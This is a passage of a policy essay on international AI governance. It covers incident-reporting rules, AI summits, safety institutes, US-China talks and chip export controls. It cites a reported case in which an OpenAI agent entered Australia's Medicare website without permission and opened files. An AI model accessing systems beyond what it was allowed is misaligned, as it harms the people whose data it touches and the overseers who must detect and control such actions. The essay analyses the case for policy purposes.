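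Australian agencies had not detected the breach themselves. Even after the email, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it.

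Here a company reported to a foreign government, which is weak evidence of whether governments would report to one another. But the case shows how an incident can stay unknown without anyone deciding to hide it. If OpenAI had not reviewed its records, the United States could have truthfully told its partners that it knew of no such breach.

### What an incident notice would need

An agreement would first need a threshold for what states must report. A rule based on behaviour, such as an agent entering a system without permission, would have covered the Medicare breach, which did too little damage to fall under a rule based on deaths or financial losses. Behaviour is the better test for early warnings, because the same fault could do far more harm elsewhere. But if the rule also covered every failed attempt, governments might receive more notices than they could read. Bucknall and colleagues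 suggest that states start by agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident and on who should receive which information about it. Existing public databases depend on news articles, so they miss incidents that never become public.

The deadline for notice depends on when the reporting period starts. If a treaty allowed ten days from the Medicare breach itself, notice would have been due more than six weeks before OpenAI's first known record of the breach. If the ten days ran from 12 August, notice would have been due on 22 August and OpenAI would have been 19 days late. The second rule is fairer, but it rewards companies that avoid looking for problems. States could correct this by requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do and review them regularly.

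A government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it, so national law would need to give companies a shorter deadline than the treaty gives states. The first notice could be brief, with a fuller report to follow, because waiting for a complete explanation would delay the warning.

The notice also has to reach someone who will read it. Each state could name an office that is staffed day and night and must acknowledge every message. A company could alert the affected state and its own government at the same time, so neither government would have to wait for the other.

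Confidentiality matters because a useful notice may explain how to repeat the attack. OpenAI told Australia which weakness its agent had found, and the government closed the portal and moved the data. If the details had become public first, other attackers could have used them. The affected state should receive the details immediately, while other members should get a warning that leaves out the method. The public should get a summary once the weakness is fixed.

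Companies may still keep quiet about incidents if they fear punishment. Albanese said the Australian inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Promising immunity would encourage reports but weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. A reasonable compromise would reduce penalties for prompt, complete reports and increase them for late or false ones. The incident channel the United States and China have agreed to set up will need rules on all these points.

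### What rivals could share

Sharing safety research can make AI safer, but it can also help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperation in four areas of research. Cooperation could speed up the development of dangerous abilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, reveal secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Example of a risk | How suitable for rivals |
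|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A partner secretly adds a flaw that later lets it fake compliance | More suitable |
| Protocols, such as incident definitions and safety procedures | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies | More suitable |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | A partner uses it to build more capable models | Less suitable |
| Evaluations, or tests of models | Testing techniques also improve a rival's models | Less suitable |

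A state that shared its best testing techniques could help its rival's models catch up, because the techniques that testers work out to show what a model can do can also make it more useful. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers and developers both use such instructions, the former to measure a model's abilities and the latter to make better products. Sharing tests of hacking or weapons knowledge could also reveal what a government knows about those subjects.

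These judgements are about whole areas, and each has exceptions. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing general testing software, such as the British and Singaporean programs used in the first joint exercise, or in jointly testing whether models produce false or biased content. Research on verification can be sensitive when it requires detailed knowledge of a country's chips. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area, so a riskier project might still be worth more than a safer one.

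Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

For AI, Washington and Beijing could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident and working together on verification devices. They could open the designs to outside experts, who would check them for hidden flaws. Joint tests of the most dangerous abilities would be much harder. Each country could instead test its own models under agreed rules and report only whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would keep the test questions and techniques secret, but neither country could easily tell how thoroughly the other had tested.

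## The record of AI commitments between states so far

Governments began making joint promises about frontier AI in November 2023. Nearly all are voluntary. Few contain a number or a deadline, so most would be hard to break. Governments have done some of what they promised, but in several cases they had started the work before they signed.

### Four summits

| Summit | Who joined | What governments promised |
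|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To identify shared risks and support a common scientific understanding of them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China did not | To work towards shared risk thresholds for frontier models |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India; the United States and UK refused | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
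| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, UK and China | To cooperate voluntarily on access to AI and on trustworthy systems |

At the Bletchley Park summit, governments accepted in writing that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Britain commissioned a shared scientific report on the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has led two editions. The report is probably the clearest effect of the summits, because no comparable report was under way beforehand. The British safety institute is weaker evidence of their effect, because Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it a week before the summit and it grew out of a task force his government had set up earlier that year.

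A smaller group of states, without China, also agreed at Bletchley that governments should help test powerful models before release. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies took part voluntarily, so a developer could have refused without breaking any rule.

Ministers made the most testable promise at the Seoul summit. They said they would work on thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without extra safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They had not agreed on any when that summit met nine months later, but the promise was worded loosely enough that no government had clearly broken it.

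Sixteen companies also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks explaining when they would hold a model back, and many did. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by then, so the promise could have made a difference mainly to companies that had none.

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. A year later both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, although Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had just told the summit there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration created no duty to test or limit AI models, so signing it did not contradict his position.

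More states have joined as the promises have become easier to keep, which is what Barrett's model of treaties would predict. But four summits are a very small sample, and each host chose its own theme.

### The safety institutes change their mandates

The network of government institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China was not among them. The members promised to share research and develop common testing methods, and their three joint exercises fulfilled part of that promise.

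Two leading members then changed direction. In February 2025, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre's tasks included resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Neither government broke a commitment, because no treaty sets out what an institute in the network must do. Both institutes still test models for dangerous abilities, so the changes were smaller than the new names suggest. But a partner that had relied on the American institute to support common safety rules would have had no grounds for complaint.

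Institutes also depend on the companies they examine. Chatham House, a research institute in London, notes that regulators mostly rely on voluntary access or on what developers report about themselves. Britain gave its institute £100 million for two years. Chatham House estimates that the major private laboratories spend more than that in a week.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Only one of these agreements is a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the UK, the EU and Israel were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It was still not in force a year after it opened for signature.

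Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that affect them. The exemptions matter more for frontier AI:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.
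- Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities, but may choose other measures to deal with private companies.

A company that trains a very powerful model and keeps it in the laboratory would usually fall under the research exemption. A state could therefore ratify the convention and comply with every article without checking any large training runs.

The parties will report to a conference of their own representatives, which has no inspectors and no power to impose penalties. The EU plans to carry out the convention mainly through its AI Act, which it had already passed. The convention therefore adds little to what EU members must already do, though it could change more in countries without such a law.

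### How the G7 reports and gets its grades

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of seven large democracies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. Companies that follow it promise to test their models, protect them against theft and report incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025, and twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, filed the first reports that April.

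Each organisation answers the same questions about how it manages risk, which makes practices easier to compare. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them against the organisation's records. The answers are weak evidence of compliance, because an organisation with poor practices can decline to take part or make them sound better than they are. Large developers had already published much of the same material.

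The G7's own promises do get an outside assessment. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto picks out a selection of commitments after each summit and scores every member on each one. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. The group averages the scores and converts the average, s, to a percentage:

compliance = 50 × (s + 1).

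A compliance score of 50% can mean that every member did part of what it promised. G7 members have averaged about 75% across all subjects.

The score depends heavily on a promise's depth. Suppose the seven countries and the EU promise to hold a workshop on AI safety, and all of them take part. They score 100%. Suppose they also promise to pass laws that require tests before a model's release. Two pass such laws, three draft bills and three do nothing. The average is (2 − 3)/8 = −0.125, which converts to about 44%. The second promise scores less than half as high as the first, even though it led two members to change their laws.

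States' AI commitments are often easy to meet. At their 2024 summit in Italy, for example, G7 leaders promised an action plan on AI at work, and their labour ministers adopted one three months later. A member could comply in full by approving a document. The method used to score compliance also cannot show whether a government adopted a policy because of the summit or had already planned it.

### The United Nations

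In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's job is to summarise research without telling governments what to do, and its remit excludes military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and one other country voting against.

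States kept their promise to appoint the experts, but it required very little of them. The panel's work also overlaps with the report that Bengio leads, so governments would have had a scientific summary without the panel. Its contribution is that countries without frontier developers helped choose its members, which may make those countries readier to accept its findings.

Chatham House doubts that the UN can go much further. The UN cannot overrule sovereign states on technology, and deciding by consensus tends to weaken a text until the least willing government will accept it.

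### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and did not meet again in that format, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed later that year that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina describes what followed as a two-year freeze.

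Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could hold the talks because it was "in the lead". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments also worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. Either government can act on that worry without slowing its own AI development.

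The first session of a new US–China AI dialogue took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which carries the Chinese commerce ministry's statement, names Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the dialogue's leaders. Diplomats and security officials had run the 2024 talks. The new dialogue has powerful sponsors who meet often, but a breakdown over tariffs could interrupt it.

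Each government then published its own account of the agreement. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, published *Urgent* (2026) the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American text.

| | American account | Chinese account |
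|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both sides agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A two-way communication channel | A communication channel |

China neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had accepted the new term. Its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint. The difference seems to be only in wording, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But it would matter if either side later argued that the channel covered only systems much smarter than people, since nearly all the incidents so far would then fall outside it.

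The bigger problem is that neither text makes clear what kind of incident would trigger the channel or what a notice would contain, as Berkowitz points out. Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about the trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected it to include an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare website would have met Triolo's standard but not Chan's.

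Chinese negotiators appear to want firmer rules. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, citing a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, reports that they wanted to define major risks first and then agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly and in what detail. They also wanted to agree on what to do about a government that failed to report. That last item would turn an offer to talk into an obligation, and the American side has not publicly taken it up.

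Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not promise that either country would test any particular model, accept the other's results or delay a release. Each government could fulfil its part of the exchange by describing tests its institutes already run.

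A week later the channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, says the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials. Those officials would probably call each other in a serious crisis anyway. A permanent channel would help most with smaller or more technical incidents, where a named office could respond before ministers heard of the problem.

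### The oral understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then, in the same interview, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A single drone strike would fall under the first wording but might not be "major" enough for the second.

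According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes the understanding. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the two leaders did issue a joint written declaration with Vladimir Putin that day, which said that a nuclear war must never be fought. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives China's account of the AI discussion. In it, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, which is a broader and vaguer aim than the understanding.

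The understanding may not have changed either country's plans. American policy already kept a person involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a 2012 Pentagon rule required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The understanding also leaves considerable room for automation. In September the United States announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. In February both countries had declined to endorse written principles on military AI at a summit in Spain, where 35 of the 85 governments present accepted them.

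Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The next session of the formal dialogue was due the same month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but public reports do not establish that it took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen is a poor substitute for the working session that the two governments had promised. On the public record, they have held one session since they agreed to resume the dialogue, and have exchanged neither a formal incident notice nor a set of testing methods.

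### Why both accept talks but not limits

Trump has given competition as his main reason. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, he said he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese companies, according to Lianhe Zaobao. In November, Bessent added a security argument, calling Chinese models dangerous and saying, in Frudd's account, that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

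A cap on both countries would not necessarily end the United States' lead, and might even preserve it. The objection makes more sense if Trump wants more than a lead. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters after Shenzhen. In the models of two rivals, a government that values victory so highly has the most reason to break an agreement, or never to sign one, unless it also thinks a race will very likely end in disaster.

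Trump's other objections are narrower. He told Fox News that he could accept "reasonable" rules, but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value, so this objection depends on how much a rule would cost. VOA reported that at the Shenzhen summit he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That objection applies to international bodies, and may leave room for a deal that only Washington and Beijing control.

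The US government signs agreements with several partners when those agreements protect American technology. In November the United States and nine others, including Japan, India and the UK, signed a declaration on AI supply chains, agreeing to work together against theft and smuggling. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

China's stated objections are mostly about fairness. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China said every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies to hold others back. In September 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington meant China had moved towards the American approach of narrow safety talks. The ministry's spokesman replied that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

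If China believes it can catch up with the United States in AI, it has good reason to refuse a limit now, because the limit could make its second place permanent. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, says he thinks Washington wants to manage risks together with China while keeping its own technological advantage.

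Inspection is another obstacle. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States has similar secrets, and its companies would also resist inspection. The distrust already extends to ordinary products. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, notes that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while Alibaba banned its staff from using the American model Claude after a Chinese database reported a backdoor in it.

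Talks avoid most of these objections because they don't restrict either country's computing power and each side decides what to reveal. For that reason, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and keeping export controls off the agenda. This advice fits what both governments will currently accept, but it would leave the incident channel without the domestic rules Triolo thinks it needs first, which would require AI companies to report serious incidents. Each government could adopt such rules without waiting for the other.

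## Enforcement tools and the experience of chip export controls

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI and one of them broke the agreement, the other would have to respond itself. It would have six main options. No state has used any of them to enforce an AI agreement, so the speeds and costs below are rough judgements.

| Response | Who can use it | How fast it works | Cost to the user | Would a great power believe the threat? |
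|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming its own development | States with frontier developers | Weeks to months | The dangers of a race return | Yes, unless a race looks worse than falling behind |
| Denying chips or models | States that make chips, chip-making tools or leading models | Minutes for a hosted model, years for chips | Lost sales, retaliation | Yes, because the United States already does it |
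| Closing markets | Large importers | Days to impose, months to hurt | Higher prices, retaliation | Yes for tariffs, less so for an embargo |
| Withholding shared benefits | Whoever supplies them | Days | Usually small | Yes, but the loss may be too small to matter |
| Sabotage or force | States with strong cyber or military forces | Hours, after long preparation | Possible war | More for covert sabotage than for open strikes |
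| Technical prevention | Whoever controls the chips' digital keys | At once | Dependence on the device | It needs no threat, but the hardware is not ready |

Withdrawing shared data might be enough when a state files its incident reports late. A breakout leaves much less time to respond, and probably only a restart, sabotage or technical prevention could work fast enough.

Chip denial takes effect slowly because a state keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a state owns a million H100s and sets out to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP by running 32,000 of them for 90 days. If its suppliers cut it off the day after the run began, it could still finish on time. Denial hurts a state that will need many more chips later, so it works better as a standing restriction than as a response to a breakout.

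### What an imposed limit can teach

American chip export controls are the closest real test of limiting a rival's compute. They provide evidence of how many chips get past a ban and how a ban affects both countries over several years. Smuggling is not evidence of whether Beijing would keep an agreement, because China never agreed to the controls.

An agreed limit might be evaded less than export controls, because both sides would have reasons to keep it and inspectors could visit Chinese sites. It might also be evaded more, because a government that secretly helped to break it could use its own ports, banks and intelligence service, which most smugglers cannot.

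### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US chip export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an expansion of these controls since October 2022, with interruptions.

| Date | What the United States did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell the fastest AI chips and many chip-making tools to China | Nvidia designed chips just inside the limits, such as the H800 |
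| October 2023 | Extended the controls to the H800 | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-speed memory and more tools | China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Companies and allies protested, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Washington reversed course within months |
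| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 sales case by case | Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips in other countries | China threatened countermeasures |

If a treaty limited chips by a single technical measure, manufacturers would have a strong incentive to design around that measure, as Nvidia did with the H800.

Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, a faster chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Under the January rule, sales to China cannot exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent party must test the chips in the United States, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). H200s that enter the United States on their way to China also face a 25% tariff.

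Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August China let in a limited number of the chips. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, nearly 19 times as many as the forbidden run in the example needs.

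Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. American law still allows BIS to license them. The policy could change again, because Trump has since helped Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, return as Nvidia's chief executive. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump also suggested in an interview that month that the United States could sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

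### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one in a third country. A new US rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

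At the useful speed assumed in the earlier example, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest cap in the eight proposals compared above. They would take more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore allows moderately large training runs but blocks the largest ones. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the threshold simply by splitting a run between them.

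The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. An owner who starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company needs a new licence. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

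The rule may face a court challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its controls, and it had asked Congress for a law extending them to cover it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS now appears to claim authority over such rentals without such a law.

The firm also sees signs of a split within the government. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Earlier in the year, the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A state deciding whether to break an AI agreement would have to guess which part of the American government would choose the response, which makes a threat of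 long-term chip denial less believable.

### Smuggling and location checks

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If each chip matched an H100, 140,000 would be enough for four of the forbidden training runs at once, while 10,000 would be less than a third of the number needed for one. The range is too wide to show whether the controls were mostly working or failing.

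Before the latest rule, another think tank, the Institute for Progress, expected smuggling to supply 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If that is right, legal rental was a much bigger gap in the controls than smuggling.

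Prosecutors have dealt with only part of the illegal chip trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or very roughly 5,000 chips. A much larger case may follow. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Mint's *Xi Jinping calls for free and open trade*, but nobody has proved this in court.

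Sellers can also act without a prosecution. Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July 2026 and told data-centre operators that most of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*.

No international system uses location checks on chips yet, but in December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets a data centre's owner check where its chips are. Members of the US Congress had proposed making such checks compulsory when they introduced the Chip Security Act that May. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote-shutdown features, and the company denied that its chips had secret backdoors. Beijing's reaction suggests that it would want to inspect any such feature before accepting it in a treaty.

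A location check could reveal that someone had moved a chip from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting the chip in Malaysia. For rented chips, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers. A data centre can get those checks wrong or falsify them.

### Effects on Chinese AI

Chinese developers have continued to train strong models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to satisfy the first rule. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that he worried more about a shortage of advanced chips than a shortage of money.

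China's chip makers face a harder restriction, because they cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and its domestic competitors. James reports that Chinese chips dominated the home market by August 2026.

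These observations do not settle how effective the controls were. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The controls probably reduced China's supply of computing power in the short run and sped up its search for substitutes. For a treaty, this means the threat of chip denial weakens each time a state carries it out for long enough to make its rival self-sufficient.

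### Retaliation and allies

China's best means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and is the leading supplier of several other minerals. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China announced broad controls on rare earths, which are used in magnets and weapons. After Trump and Xi met that October, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

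An unwritten bargain then helped keep relations calm. According to El Espectador's *Restricciones de EE.UU. a chips de IA presentan un dilema a Xi*, Washington would avoid new technology restrictions and Beijing would keep minerals flowing to the United States. Because the terms were not written down, neither side could prove a breach when American officials later said that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and China said that the November rule violated what the two leaders had agreed.

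Beijing threatened countermeasures but did not impose them immediately. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to late January, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was waiting to see how Washington would enforce the rule. Such patience can preserve an agreement after a disputed act, but it would be dangerous during a breakout.

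The controls also depend on allies. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and both the Netherlands and Japan restricted more chip-making tools in 2023. Southeast Asian governments have less reason to help because they want investment in data centres. The November rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to American companies there if the companies meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian data centre may therefore need a licence that its American competitor does not, which makes the policy look partly commercial.

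### Certifying whole jurisdictions

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues, drawing on aviation audits, proposed an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether each country's laws and regulators met an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse goods from uncertified ones if the supply chain included AI, and could also deny them the materials for building AI.

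Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

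The H200 episode counts against this plan as a way to influence China. Beijing kept most of the chips out when Washington offered them, so a threat to withhold similar chips would have less force. Import bans would also be hard to enforce, because a car designed with uncertified AI looks like any other car. The United States, for its part, might not accept foreign auditors.

Certification could still work on countries that host data centres but cannot make their own chips. Shortly before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Keeping such countries from becoming havens would be valuable even if the two leading powers needed a separate deal.

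### Audits with the power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow training above a compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine each model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Someone would then have to decide what is unacceptable, even though tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. The country with the leading developer would lose the most from a pause, so it would have the most reason to dispute the result. If American agencies cannot agree on whether to sell a chip, American and Chinese institutes may struggle to agree on whether a model could cause a disaster.

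Scholefield and colleagues review two ways to make that decision easier. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, so that uncertainty would count against release. Luca Righetti would design tests whose results could persuade sceptical governments, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. States could agree on such a test before they knew whose model would fail it. But a government could still ignore the order to pause, so the treaty would also need penalties.

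### Sharing the benefits

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, prevent dangerous systems from spreading, and share the benefits of safe ones. These benefits would compensate states for the burden of regulation, and a state that broke the rules could lose its share.

The main difficulty is that the leader might stop sharing once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Suppose a country loses 10 a year through restraint and the leader promises it benefits worth 12. If the country sees a 25% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and stop sharing, the promise is worth only 9, and the country should refuse.

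The leader could pay in advance, but the recipient might then take the money and leave. Small, regular instalments reduce the risk for both sides. The leader could also share things it cannot take back, such as medical discoveries, and keep the right to cut off model access after a breach. Such an offer would probably attract countries without frontier AI. China's response to the H200 chip suggests that a rival may reject even a useful benefit if accepting it would leave the country dependent on the leader.

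### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can already deter one another from seeking AI dominance, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival approaching a decisive lead could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. No state would try for such a lead, because it would expect this response.

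Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a response to a visible attack, deterrence by sabotage requires a state to recognise a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. AI research gives no clear signal of how close a project is to success. Researchers at RAND doubted in 2025 that sabotage could reliably stop a project, and warned that it could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also lists preventive war among the dangers of a race, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate others.

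The best-known precedent for enforcement by sabotage, the Stuxnet computer worm, had mixed results. It damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and enriched more uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the threat does not have to be certain to work, because even a moderate chance of losing an enormous investment might deter a state. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities. The threat could also give both sides a reason to accept inspections, which would show there was nothing to attack. The threat makes more sense as pressure to reach an agreement than as a replacement for one, since a false alarm could be catastrophic.

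### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty rules into the AI agents that governments use. An agent would follow its instructions unless they required it to violate a chosen treaty. An agent managing a data centre, for example, could refuse to start a training run above the agreed compute limit. Other states would not need to monitor every instruction a government gave its agents.

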